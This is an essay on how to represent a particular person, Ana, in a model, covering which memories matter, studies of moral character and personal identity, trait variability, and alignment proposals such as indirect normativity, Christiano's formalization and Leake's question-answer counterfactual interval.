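Suppose people ask a model of Ana 10,000 questions a year, and 3,000 of them depend on legal Portuguese. If a model without her professional knowledge would still get 80 per cent of these right, including that knowledge adds 600 correct answers and raises overall accuracy by 6 percentage points. Only one question in the year is about the will, so including her memory of the biscuit tin adds one correct answer and raises accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Anyone who judged the model by its average accuracy could leave out that memory without noticing a difference.

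Ana's family would notice, because $v$ is very different for them. If they can't find the will, a court may divide her property as if she had never written one. These numbers are invented, but the difference in scale is realistic.

Relatives also ask different questions. A husband who wants to know whether he is talking to something like his wife will ask what they called their first car, rather than pick at random from the 10,000. He chooses that question because a stranger could not guess the answer. For him, $p$ is high for the very facts that are useless to the agency.

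Keeping a promise may also depend on a private fact. If Ana told a dying friend, and nobody else, that she would pay for the friend's daughter to go to college, a representation with all of Ana's honesty and generosity would still fail to keep the promise, because neither the promise nor the daughter's name can be inferred from those traits.

Secrets complicate this, because including one may be a betrayal. Ana's friend did not agree to let engineers read about her son in a file. But if the builder leaves the secret out, the representation might tell the boy that he has his father's nose. Ana could record only that the boy's parentage is a painful subject that she avoids. That would protect her friend in most conversations without revealing why it is painful.

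### Whether particular memories matter in themselves

So far we have valued memories for what they allow someone to do. One could object that this misses their role in connecting a person's attitudes to real people and events. Ana loves a man with whom she once spent a night in a railway station, and she feels guilty about the afternoon she refused to lend her sister money. If a builder replaced her memory of that afternoon with a general tendency to feel guilty about meanness, the resulting character would be more or less conscientious but would have no particular person to apologise to.

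This seems right, but it supports keeping less than it first appears to. Wearing loved Deborah and recognized her when she came in, although he could describe almost nothing of their life together. Recognition and feeling kept his love attached to her, and another kind woman of the same age would not have satisfied it. Similarly, Ana could know as a fact that she refused her sister the money and that her sister lost her flat as a result, as K.C. knew facts about his life before 1981. That would be enough for her to owe an apology and to know whom she owed it to.

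Ana would lose her memory of experiencing the afternoon, including her sister's face when she said no. Some people would find an apology without that memory hollow. Others would accept it, since we accept apologies from people who were drunk at the time and have only heard what they did. The objection gives a builder a strong reason to keep the facts that connect Ana to particular people, and a weaker reason to keep her memories of the events.

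### The story of a life

The philosopher Marya Schechtman gives a different reason for keeping memories. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), she distinguishes two questions about personal identity. One is whether a person today is the same person as someone in the past, which Locke proposed to test by memory. The other is which actions, experiences and traits truly belong to a person and make them who they are. Her answer to the second, the narrative self-constitution view, is that people make themselves persons of a particular kind by understanding their lives as stories, in which what happens now gets its meaning from what came before and what they expect to follow.

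Most of Ana's story influences her without her thinking about it, and she does not have to tell it to anybody, even herself. For example, a delay annoys her more than it annoys her colleagues because she once lost a client through lateness and has spent years rebuilding her reputation. But Schechtman requires that Ana be able to explain parts of her life when asked, and that her story broadly fit the facts. If Ana sincerely said she had been an astronaut when she never had, that career would not become part of who she is.

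If Schechtman is right, a builder should choose which of the 20,000 events to keep by their place in Ana's story, not by setting a number. Two hundred that explain how she became a translator, why she left her first husband and what she hopes to do next could matter more than 10,000 chosen at random. If she married in a hurry and hardly thinks about the wedding, the long illness that she and her husband got through together might matter far more.

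Galen Strawson, in *Against Narrativity* (2004), reports that he has no sense of his life as a story and denies that a good life needs one. Schechtman could reply that the stories she describes are mostly implicit, so people may have one without noticing it. This makes her view harder to refute, but a builder would also find it harder to use, since Ana can't simply dictate a story she is largely unaware of.

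A more practical problem is that a story can be very short. A good biographer could fit the main events of Ana's life and what they meant to her into twenty pages, and a stranger could learn them. Her husband would still find that the stranger had never heard about the railway station, because an event can be important to someone else's story without being relevant to Ana's.

### Forgetting and false memory

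Ordinary forgetting does little harm, which is a reason to doubt that a representation of a person must include every memory. Adults can recall almost nothing from before the age of three or four. People who reread their old diaries often remark on how much they had forgotten. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* takes this as a sign that memories of one's life matter surprisingly little to remaining the same person. Most people probably couldn't say what they did on most days in 2015, but their families still see them as the same people.

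But people tend to keep memories they often think about, talk about or use, so forgetting isn't random. If a builder deleted a random 5 per cent of Ana's memories and facts, most of the losses would be trivial, such as what she ate for lunch years ago, but they might include the fact that her father is dead, which she would be very unlikely to forget normally. So the fact that forgetting is harmless supports leaving out what Ana was likely to forget, not an equal amount chosen at random.

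Much of what remains is also inaccurate. Cherniak describes theories in which people fill the gaps in a memory with likely details, as Spens and Burgess's model did. In a 1995 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of childhood events, supplied by relatives. One account, about getting lost in a shopping centre, was false. About a quarter of the participants came to remember it, at least partly, but most did not, so there are limits to how easily memory can be changed. Still, some of Ana's earliest memories are probably stories that her parents told her.

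A memory can be wrong in its details but right about what matters. John Dean, a lawyer in Richard Nixon's White House, testified confidently about the Watergate cover-up before the public knew that Nixon had recorded their conversations. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later compared the testimony with the transcripts. Dean had misremembered much of what people said in particular meetings, including some of his own remarks, but he was right that there had been a cover-up and that Nixon knew about it.

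This fits Schechtman's view quite well, because a story can stay largely the same despite many errors of detail. If Ana remembers rain at her wedding but the photographs show sunshine, a builder who wants to reproduce her should keep her memory of rain. Her husband has teased her about it for years, and an emulation that remembered the weather correctly would be less like her.

False memories matter more when they involve guilt or obligation. If Ana falsely remembers promising her neighbour a piano, the neighbour has no claim to it. If she falsely remembers injuring a child, she has nobody to make amends to, and a builder who knew the truth should at least tell the emulation. Particular memories therefore tie us to actual people and events only if they are broadly true. With other memories, a builder has to choose between copying Ana faithfully and treating the people she remembers fairly.

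### Which memories Ana could leave out

A reasonable rule for Ana is that a memory can be left out if it has already had its effect on her and nobody else is likely to expect her to have it. The first condition preserves her habits, skills and judgement, and the second protects everyone who shares a past with her or depends on something she knows.

Her memories of thousands of journeys to work satisfy both conditions, provided that the emulation still knows the way. Her memories of most meals, most of the contracts she has translated and her Portuguese lessons satisfy them too. Events that she witnessed alone and has never mentioned could come next. If one of them still affects how she acts, a one-sentence description might be enough. Her colleagues would object only if she had forgotten a project they were still arguing about.

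Ana's family would object much sooner. They would expect her to know who they are, what they are like and what she has been through with them, and they would notice if she had to ask. Some of these memories, such as the night in the railway station, have little effect on how she behaves in general. But her husband remembers that night too, and if she did not, he would be the only person left who remembered it. The promise about the college fees has to stay even though no relative would miss it, because the friend's daughter might one day rely on it.

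The rule covers what other people could reasonably complain about, but Ana may want to keep more than that. She might treasure the memory of a solitary walk by the sea that changed nothing and that nobody else knows about. The emulation can omit this memory if it is only for her husband or the publisher. But if she hopes to wake up as the emulation, she is the one who would miss the memory, and her own wish to keep it is reason enough.

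## How to represent character and values

Suppose an emulation of Ana has every memory she and her family wanted it to keep, but it lies to her husband and enjoys upsetting him. He might well say that it isn't Ana, and be quicker to say so than if it were kind but had forgotten their wedding. Several experiments suggest that most people would agree with him. It is less clear what they would mean by this, or what a builder would have to copy to reproduce Ana's character.

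### Losing one's memory and losing one's conscience

Blok, Newman and Rips (2005) told people about Jim, who needs a brain transplant after a car accident. In one version, the patient who wakes up thinks just as Jim did. In the other, he has lost Jim's memories. People were more likely to deny that the patient was still Jim if the memories were gone. This shows that memory matters to such judgements, but it doesn't show how much memory matters compared with the rest of the mind, because neither version removed anything else.

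Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, added the missing comparisons. Each of 148 Americans read one version of Jim's story and rated the statement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 for complete agreement to 7 for complete disagreement. The average was 2.3 when nothing in his mind had changed, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, and 3.7 both in the version where he had lost his memories and in the one where he had lost his desires. Only the loss of his moral conscience raised the average above the neutral point of 4, to 4.8. Compared with no mental change, losing his memories raised the average by 1.4 points, slightly more than half the 2.5-point rise from losing his conscience.

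In a second experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one feature of a person's mind, and rated how much the person would change, from 0 to 100 per cent. Moral traits averaged 61 per cent, other personality traits 52 and memories 39. But scores varied widely between memories. Losing memories of commuting scored 22 per cent, whereas losing traumatic memories scored 66, slightly more than losing empathy. If the only memories on the list had been traumatic ones and cherished ones of time spent with parents, memories would have averaged 59 per cent, close to the 61 for moral traits. The averages therefore depend on what the experimenters put on the list.

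Strohminger and Nichols told 118 people that someone's "true self" had been reincarnated and asked which of two traits was more likely to have survived. People chose honesty in 89 per cent of the trials that included it, intelligence in 38 per cent and messiness in 6 per cent. They chose each of the ten moral traits more often than any of the ten others. However, asking what belongs to the true self isn't quite the same as asking what a person needs to survive.

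### What relatives of dementia patients report

Cases like Jim's are rare, but many people have watched a relative's mind change. For *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly patients' spouses, recruited through online support groups for three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often makes patients dishonest, tactless or indifferent to others. Alzheimer's disease typically damages memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly affects movement.

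One question was how much the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.2 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, 3.4 for Alzheimer's disease and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. Relatives reported about the same loss of everyday functioning in all three groups, so overall severity doesn't explain the differences.

Strohminger and Nichols then estimated the effect of each kind of change while holding the others constant. If a patient's moral character had changed by one standard deviation more, the patient's identity seemed to have changed by about 0.73 standard deviations more. The figure for memory loss was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Change in traits unrelated to morality, such as humour and curiosity, also had no detectable effect. Difficulty with language had a small effect, at 0.15.

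These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. The moral estimate combined fifteen ratings, but the memory estimate relied on one, which is a noisier measure and so makes the effect look smaller than it is. In a separate analysis of the 114 relatives of Alzheimer's patients, which combined five memory ratings, the estimated effect of memory loss rose to 0.28, compared with 0.52 for moral change. The 0.28 was not statistically significant, but a real effect of that size could easily miss significance in such a small sample. The study supports the claim that moral change matters more to relatives than memory loss, and gives much weaker support to the claim that memory loss doesn't matter.

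The same relative rated both the patient's morals and the patient's identity. A woman who feels that her husband has become a stranger may rate him as less loyal because of that feeling. Ratings of his behaviour from someone outside the family would help rule this out.

### Changes for the better and for the worse

The standard example of a changed character is Phineas Gage, an American railway worker. In 1848 an iron bar shot through his skull, and he became so much more unpleasant that people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". The usual explanation is that he had changed too much. *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (Tobia, 2015) tested this explanation by reversing the direction of the change.

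Half of his 140 participants read about a kind Phineas who became cruel after the accident, and half about a cruel Phineas who became kind. They then rated whether they agreed with Art, who thinks Phineas has changed but is still the same person, or with Bart, who thinks Phineas no longer exists and somebody else has taken his place. On a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Art) to 7 (strong agreement with Bart), the average was 2.61 when Phineas improved and 3.26 when he got worse. The two changes were equally large, so people must consider more than the size of a change. But both averages were below the midpoint of 4, so participants on average leaned towards Art's view even when Phineas became cruel.

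Tobia found a similar difference with a character of Parfit's, a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and wants to give them to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, and tells her to regard a husband without his ideals as someone else. In middle age, he asks for her consent to revoke it. Participants were more inclined to think he was a different man in this version than in one where a young opponent of socialism later comes to favor giving the land away. Someone who thinks the land should stay in the family would presumably see the first change as an improvement and the second as a decline.

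*Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral change, whether for better or worse, disrupts perceived identity more than memory loss does. It also reports that people who score higher on a questionnaire for psychopathic traits give morality less extra weight, or none. Whether an emulation with Ana's memories and a worse character seems to be Ana may therefore depend partly on the character of the person judging.

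### Whether "not the same person" means somebody else

Starmans and Bloom (2018) objected in *Nothing Personal* that many of these experiments confuse similarity with identity. When a generous man becomes a thief who kicks dogs, people who call him a different person may mean only that he has changed qualitatively, not that he is numerically a different person.

In *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018) replied that similarity can't explain the results. A thief who becomes generous differs from his earlier self just as much as someone who changes for the worse, yet people tend to say he is still the same person and has found his true self. They also cited statistical analyses in which beliefs about a morally good essence accounted for judgements of identity, but judgements of similarity did not. They think the relatives of Gage and of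 dementia patients meant something deeper than that a nice man had become unpleasant.

Starmans and Bloom accepted the asymmetry but not the conclusion. In *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, published alongside the reply, they point out that even if kindness is the most important thing about Bob, he could lose it without ceasing to exist. People also say "I'm not myself today" without meaning it literally. If surgeons put Fred's brain into Bob's body, we would give the resulting person a new legal identity, but nobody proposes this for a man who turns cruel.

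*One—but not the same* (Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, 2022) tested this by asking people who read Tobia's story how many people it described, apart from Art, Bart and the doctors. The study analysed answers from 268 of its 301 participants. The effect appeared again, with averages of 2.65 for improvement and 3.32 for decline, but 93 per cent answered "one" in the improvement version and 92 per cent in the decline version. Participants also agreed strongly that the man after the accident had originally been kind and had then become cruel, which would be false if he had only just come into existence.

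This is good evidence for Starmans and Bloom's view, because the same participants who were more inclined to side with Bart about the cruel Phineas still counted only one man. The experiments therefore can't show that Ana would cease to exist if her emulation turned out cruel, or that she would survive in a kind one. Urminsky and Bartels think most people consider more than numerical identity when they think about identity over time. In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Knobe says the changed man is obviously still Phineas in one sense, and the puzzle is why he also seems not to be.

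The weaker sense matters a lot to Ana's husband. He could believe that the emulation is his wife and still feel that he lives with a stranger. In the dementia survey, relationships had deteriorated more where moral character had changed more, and how far the patient still seemed the same person accounted for the link. One survey can't establish which came first, but losing the sense of knowing one's wife could plausibly damage a marriage.

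### What people value most and what sets Ana apart

These studies don't show that Ana's moral character is what most needs recording. The experiments removed empathy or conscience altogether, and nearly everyone has some of both, so a builder doesn't need to get them from Ana, just as a builder doesn't need to get common knowledge from her. Strohminger and Nichols point out that near-universal traits such as the capacity for empathy affected judgements more than distinctive ones such as hating broccoli. So people can regard a trait as essential to Ana even though it doesn't distinguish her from her neighbours.

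Ana's character lies in how she combines and applies these shared capacities. She may be scrupulous about contracts but careless about returning books, or forgive rudeness easily but never forgive a lie. If a builder replaced her particular conscience with an average one, her husband would probably notice, though perhaps not immediately. No experiment described here tested this.

Purpose may matter as well. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose report three studies in which losing one's purpose directly affected judgements of identity and losing one's moral character did not. If this is right, an emulation of Ana that was as honest as ever but no longer cared about translation might seem less like her than an unscrupulous one that still cared about it. Their work was a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than the larger studies, but it is a reason not to treat "character" as another word for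 morals.

### Why a trait score predicts single acts badly

A questionnaire is the obvious way to record Ana's character. A trait score summarises her answers and places her relative to other people, for example at the 80th percentile for patience. Such scores are easy to collect, and someone who has never met Ana can understand them.

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel challenged the usefulness of trait scores. He argued that the correlation between a trait score and what someone does in a particular situation is rarely above about 0.3. The square of the correlation gives the share of variation explained, so a score usually explains no more than about 9 per cent of the variation in what people do. Suppose you bet that, of two strangers, the one with the higher patience score will be more patient in a queue this afternoon. If the correlation is 0.3, and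 scores and behaviour follow a normal distribution, you would win about 60 per cent of such bets, compared with 50 per cent if you tossed a coin.

Some psychologists concluded that situations control behaviour and that stable character is largely an illusion. Others replied that a single act is a poor measure of character. Similarly, a footballer's goals in one match are a poor guide to how many he will score in the next, but his total for one season is a decent guide to his total for the following season.

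A standard formula shows how much averaging helps. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, across people, between patience on one occasion and patience on another. If we average each person's patience over $n$ occasions, and then over $n$ different ones, the correlation between the two averages is

$$r_n = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

In the studies of momentary behaviour described earlier, $\rho$ was between .18 and .33 for the five standard personality dimensions, so this example uses .25. For single occasions, $r_1$ is then .25, which is about as low as Mischel would have expected. It rises to .77 with ten occasions and .92 with 35. Ana's patience at 3 pm on a Tuesday hardly predicts her patience at 3 pm on Wednesday, but her average for this week could predict next week's average very well. The formula assumes that departures from a person's average are unrelated from one occasion to the next.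 A migraine that lasts all week would violate this assumption, so the real figures are probably somewhat lower.

### How much one person varies

William Fleeson, whose work led to whole trait theory, studied this variation by asking people several times a day, for about two weeks, how they had behaved during the previous hour. An individual's behaviour typically varied about as much as people's averages differed from one another, and often more. Most people who seemed introverted on average were quite outgoing some of the time. Yet each person's average was very stable from one week to the next.

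The same value of $\rho$ means that the variance of momentary patience is three times as large within people as between their averages. A typical person's standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, times that of the averages. If people's averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, Ana would typically be about 9 points above or below her own average. If a colleague's average is 5 points lower than hers, she would be the more patient of the two only about two thirds of the time.

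To represent Ana's patience, the builder needs to know when she is patient as well as how often. An emulation that was always exactly as patient as Ana is on average would have the right score, but it would never snap at people as she occasionally does, and her husband might find that unnerving to live with. Adding random variation could match the spread of her behavior too, but the emulation would then sometimes snap at a frightened child and wait calmly for a train that was making it miss a deadline, even if Ana tends to do the opposite.

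### Patience as a set of responses to situations

Two imaginary farmers illustrate how character and situation combine. In *Without his cookies, he's just a monster*, Brockbank, Yang and colleagues showed 150 people an animated farm where Hope and Prudence each have ten steps to collect berries from scattered trees. Only some trees show how many berries they hold. Hope expects each of the others to hold eight berries, and Prudence expects two, but they otherwise plan in the same way.

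If every tree on the plot were visible, the optimistic and pessimistic farmers would behave alike. Where Hope goes also depends on which corner she starts from, so an observer could mistake a good starting place for good judgement. To describe her character, we would have to say what she does about mystery trees rather than how many berries she collects on average.

A representation could describe Ana's patience in the same way, by recording how likely she is to respond patiently in each kind of situation. In the invented figures below, Marta, another translator, has the same overall score as Ana.

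| | Ana | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with a beginner's questions | 90% | 30% |
| Patient with a client who keeps changing the text | 70% | 60% |
| Patient with a late train | 20% | 90% |
| Average if all three are equally common | 60% | 60% |
| Average if 80% of cases are beginners' questions and the rest are equally common | 81% | 39% |

If $p_s$ is the chance that someone is patient in situation $s$, and $w_s$ is how often that situation comes up, the average is

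$$\bar{p} = \sum_s w_s\,p_s$$

A questionnaire score mixes how a person tends to respond in each situation, which is part of her character, with how often she meets that situation, which depends largely on the life she leads. If both women took a job teaching beginners, their colleagues would soon think of Ana as patient and Marta as irritable, although neither had changed. A builder who had recorded only the 60 per cent could not have predicted this.

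Mischel himself came to a similar view. With Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright, he observed children at a summer camp and found that two children who were equally aggressive overall could be aggressive in different circumstances. One might lash out when other children teased him, and another when an adult told him off. These patterns were fairly stable, so some of the variation that made trait scores look weak was part of each child's character.

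A complete table of responses would need far more evidence than a score does. If Ana's colleagues describe 100 occasions covering 50 kinds of situation, the builder has on average two examples of each. If Ana was patient in one of the two, that tells the builder almost nothing. A sensible approach is to start from her overall average and depart from it only where there are enough examples. The trait score therefore remains useful as a first guess about situations nobody has seen her in.

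The builder must also decide which situations count as similar. Ana is impatient with late trains, but perhaps only when she has a deadline. Someone who knows that she once lost a client through lateness can guess that a slow courier would annoy her, but that she would be relaxed about a delayed flight home from a holiday. The table alone would support these guesses only if it already had rows for couriers and holidays.

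Some existing records of living people mention the situations in which a trait appears. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had stored from conversations with users who donated their data. Just over half contained psychological information. One example is a note that a user fears failure, especially in major career decisions. This is more useful than a high score for anxiety because it indicates when the fear is likely to appear, though it doesn't record what the user does about it.

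### Whether values can be separated from memory and belief

Hope's optimism is a trait, but it is also a belief, since it consists entirely of expecting mystery trees to contain eight berries. If she learned how many they really contain, her optimism would vanish. Much of human character also seems to depend on beliefs. If Ana came to believe that beginners ask questions only to waste her time, she would soon be less patient with them.

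Values are harder to reduce to beliefs, but a person needs beliefs to act on them. Suppose Ana and Marta care equally about patients' safety, and each translates a leaflet that gives a dose of 50 milligrams. Ana knows the drug and realises that the dose should be 5, so she rings the manufacturer. Marta doesn't know the drug, so she leaves the number as it is. A builder who copied Ana's concern for patients but not her knowledge would have a representation that behaves like Marta, even though its values were the same as Ana's.

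A description of some values must also include what they are about. The young Russian's ideal was about peasants, land and the injustice of owning so much of it. If a builder recorded only that he was more generous than 90 per cent of people, nobody could tell whether he would give his estates away, leave them to a hospital or buy his friends expensive dinners.

The pill experiment suggests that people understand this. Participants thought that losing the ability to recognise celebrities would change a person by 19 per cent, but that losing the ability to recognise loved ones would change them by 69 per cent, even though both are the same kind of deficit. Strohminger and Nichols infer that memory matters because it connects us to our social and moral core. One could equally say that the moral core depends on memory, because Ana can hardly be loyal to someone she doesn't know.

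In *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept*, Chen, Urminsky and Bartels (2016) propose that people have beliefs about which of a person's features cause which others, and that a feature defines the person more if it is linked to many others. Ana's memory of losing the client might be central if it explains her punctuality, her habit of checking and her dislike of late trains, while her memory of yesterday's lunch is not central because it explains nothing else about her. This account doesn't rank memory against morals, but moral traits may often seem essential because people think so much else depends on them.

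The reincarnation experiment is a problem for that explanation of why morals matter. Intelligence affects almost everything a person does, yet participants expected it to survive less often than any of the moral traits. Chen and colleagues could reply that a trait's importance depends on how many links people believe it has to the rest of the person, and that people may not think intelligence shapes someone's memories, loyalties and habits. That is possible, but testing it would require asking people which links they see.

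Values, like skills, can outlast the memories of the episodes that produced them. If losing a client taught Ana to be punctual, she could forget the client and stay punctual. Values are much harder to separate from concepts, because someone who doesn't know what a promise is can't value keeping promises.

A practical way to test whether a value depends on a person's past is to imagine giving it to somebody with a different past. Honesty, kindness to strangers and a preference for accurate work would mostly carry over. Ana's guilt about refusing her sister money would not carry over to Marta, who never refused Ana's sister any. When a value depends on the past in this way, the builder has to record what it is about together with how strong it is.

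### Why people with the same scores are not interchangeable

A questionnaire that sorts people into ten levels on each of the five standard personality dimensions has $10^5$, or 100,000, possible profiles. If the world's eight billion people were spread evenly among them, about 80,000 would share Ana's. But scores cluster around the middle, so the number would be higher if she were fairly average and lower if she were unusual. Finer scales would reduce the number, but a questionnaire isn't precise enough to support many more levels.

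As with other person-types, the translation agency might accept a substitute from the 80,000, but Ana's husband would not. People seem to be strict about this even when the match is perfect. In *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, De Freitas and Rips (2024) describe an experiment in which people read about Derek, whom a machine copies and beams to two planets at once. One copy hugs his mother and the other hugs his wife. About 70 per cent of participants said Derek had hugged both, as if he could be two people.

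De Freitas and Rips doubted that people think this way, and asked participants to imagine a machine duplicating them. Most identified with only one of the two individuals when they had any reason to prefer it. They were also less willing to say that both copies were the original after considering practical consequences, such as whether both could share a bedroom with the original's spouse. If people won't treat two exact copies as one person, they are unlikely to accept that a stranger with the same five scores is that person.

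Marta could match Ana much more closely than that and still not replace her. Suppose the two women have identical tables of responses, and both are patient with their own husbands 85 per cent of the time. If Marta moved into Ana's house, the row for strangers would apply to Ana's husband, because Marta doesn't know him. "My husband" appears in both tables but refers to different men, and only each woman's knowledge and memories determine which man it means. A builder who copied every number in Ana's table correctly would still have to add her husband's name, what he looks like and some of what the couple have been through together.

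## Asking a modelled person for judgement

A table of Ana's responses records how she tends to act, including the mistakes she makes when tired. Her publisher wants her judgement on an ambiguous clause without those mistakes, so the builder has to decide which of her states are part of her judgement and which only interfere with it.

The most detailed work on this problem comes from people trying to define goals for very powerful AI systems. They want to give such a system a person's considered judgement instead of a list of rules. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of defining an AI's values as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good the author would judge it to be after an idealised process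 of reflection. A definition like this is incomplete until it specifies who does the reflecting and what state that person is in.

### The simplest model that fits the record

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make both parts precise. For Ana, his proposal would have someone record what she sees and hears over a long period, and what she says and does in response. Ana is then defined as the simplest model that fits this record. The model is placed in an imagined setting that favours good thinking, with plenty of time and a powerful computer, and the AI adopts whatever values the model eventually settles on.

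The AI would work from its best estimate of what the modelled person would conclude, so nobody has to run the model. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay on the proposal, compares it to letting $n$ be the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define but very hard to compute exactly.

Christiano claimed that this was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it was an adequate way to control an AI. The goal would also let people who feared a catastrophe concentrate on avoiding it and leave the hard philosophical questions to a simulated person with more time.

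People are partly unpredictable, so "simplest" has to allow for some error. A standard way to do this is to measure everything in bits. Let $L(M)$ be the length of a model $M$ written as a computer program, and let $P_M(y_t)$ be the probability that it gives to Ana's actual response $y_t$, given everything recorded before it. The best model is the one that minimises

$$L(M) + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(y_t)}$$

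The first term penalises a model for being complicated, and the second penalises it for giving low probabilities to what Ana really did.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule describing how Ana answers when she is tired would add 200 bits to the model and save an average of half a bit per answer. If the record contains 300 answers, the rule saves 150 bits, so the best model leaves it out. If the record contains 1,000 answers, the rule saves 500 bits, so the best model includes it. The length of the recording could therefore determine whether the simulated Ana gets tired, even if nobody considered whether she should.

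Moods can enter in a similar way. If the recording covers only the month after her mother's funeral, the simplest explanation of Ana's sad answers may be that she is a sad person, and the model will carry a temporary mood into centuries of reflection. The model also picks up her biases. If she trusts clients with expensive letterheads more than she should, she does so as regularly as she takes care with contracts, and the formula treats both habits alike. She might notice and correct the bias in the imagined setting, but only if that is in character for her.

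### Whether the model should get hungry

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers whether a model used for moral thinking should include hunger. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But our capacity to suffer, including from hunger, seems to be part of what makes us sympathise with others. Perhaps the model should be able to get hungry but make no decisions until it has eaten. The author also thinks best while walking or lying face down on a couch, so the model may need legs and a couch. The essay argues that all such choices are ethical ones, and that they are hidden among the technical details of Christiano's proposal.

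For small questions, the publisher could check whether Ana's hunger matters by giving the clause to a hungry model of her and a well-fed one. If both translated it the same way, it would not matter which represented her better. Centuries of moral reflection are harder to check, because a slight difference in sympathy at the start could affect everything the model later reads and thinks about. The essay allows that the model's moral views might converge in the long run, whatever state it began in. The builder's choices would then matter much less, but nobody knows whether the views would converge.

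### When the simplest model is not a model of Ana

Before he made his proposal, Christiano (2011) warned of another problem with simplicity in *Hazards for formal specifications*. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a human's behaviour may consist mostly of that description. A model of Ana would then contain the laws of physics and directions for finding her. It would predict her answers very well, but it would have no separate part that anyone could take out, put in a quiet room and ask a new question.

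A milder version of this problem could affect anyone who builds a model of a person from recordings. Suppose Ana sits by a window and often remarks on the rain. If the recordings don't include her view, the model has to predict the weather to predict her remarks. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a more recent proposal for training a program to imitate a particular person, describes this as its biggest obstacle. The recorded inputs must include everything outside the person that affects what she does, so that the model has to predict only her.

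Christiano also considered that a much more powerful agent might be simulating the person. The agent could alter her surroundings and so control her answers without her realising. If it knew that someone planned to define her from those answers, it could shape them to suit itself, and the model would partly represent the agent. A search through every possible model will include models of this kind, even though the scenario is far-fetched as a description of Ana's office. Christiano doubted that any single change to the definition would solve all these problems.

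He was less worried that a slightly wrong model of a mind would be useless. In a discussion called *What is paul-boxing?*, he argued that this sensitivity to small errors makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model soon makes bad predictions and can be ruled out using the record of the person's behaviour. If too much serotonin at every synapse would make the simulated Ana cruel, a year of kind letters is strong evidence against that model. This works for errors that show up in ordinary life, but it can't rule out models that go wrong only in Ana's second century of solitary thought, because nobody has a record of that.

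In the same discussion, Christiano said that one should use whatever rough description is available to point at what people want, and have the AI ask them when the time comes, rather than specify values through a definition of a human mind. A rough description is enough for that, just as the publisher can telephone Ana without a theory of her. If the assistant who calls misunderstands her answer, she can say so.

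This is good advice while Ana can answer the phone. If she is dead or in a coma, somebody has to work out what she would have said, and must again choose what to include in the representation of her. Christiano allows that the asking might happen inside a hypothetical simulation, but that also needs a specification of the person. Even when Ana is alive and can answer, the publisher has to decide whether to call her at midnight or wait until morning.

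### A person fixed by one day

Tamsin Leake, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to pick out a person's judgement without describing the person's mind. In her scheme, called the question-answer counterfactual interval, an AI actually generates a large random file and sends it to a user's computer. The user thinks about it for a day and sends back an answer, and the AI does nothing else until the answer arrives. The AI's goal then depends on what the user would have answered if the file had contained a different question.

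If Ana is the user, her representation is Ana as she was at that desk on that day. It includes her memories, her character, her annoyance and what she ate for breakfast, because all of them would have affected the answer. Someone has to choose the day, but not which of these to keep. The AI may simulate her closely or make a rough guess, whichever it needs to get the answer right. Whether a close simulation would be someone with interests of her own is a separate question.

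Many questions take more than a day to answer. For these, Leake suggests chains, in which the file returned at the end of one imagined day becomes the question for the next. Each day begins with the same Ana in the same state, so she remembers nothing of the earlier days and has only the file to go on. This protects her from some of what might happen to someone who thought alone for centuries. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* predicts that an emulation will drift away from its original over time unless it keeps studying her, but a chain starts again from the original every day.

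But the chain also repeats whatever was wrong that morning. If Ana had a toothache that made her impatient with long arguments, she is impatient with them on all 1,000 days, and because the errors are in the same direction, they do not cancel out. Leake suggests choosing at random from a large number of real days, or using several people. Either would help with the toothache, but not with a prejudice that Ana has every day or that all the people share.

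The mathematical version, by Leake and Persson, has to find the question file in a description of the whole universe. It searches for pairs of programs, one that reads the file from a state of the world and one that replaces it with a different file of the same length and changes nothing else. The search favours programs that are simple and quick to run, and altered worlds that share as much of their past as possible with the original.

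Simplicity is therefore used to find a file rather than to define Ana, so it no longer matters if the shortest description of her includes the rest of the universe. A powerful agent might still plant a copy of the file elsewhere and supply its own answers. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by preferring the matches closest in time.

### Keeping a person's norms and discarding the rest

The philosopher June Ku thinks it is a mistake to consult the whole person. Suppose Ana is a translator who believes that her liking for a client should never affect how she reads a contract, but sometimes it does. A faithful model of Ana includes both the principle and the lapses. Ku wants to extract the principle and work out what follows from it.

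Her method assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the brain. It first looks for a decision procedure that matches the brain's workings, summarises its behaviour compactly and represents the person as being as reasonable as the facts allow. This procedure gives the person's beliefs and preferences. The method then looks for the standards the person implicitly appeals to when deciding what to value or how to decide. To find out what Ana should value, it considers many ways her thinking could continue and gives more weight to those that better satisfy her own standards.

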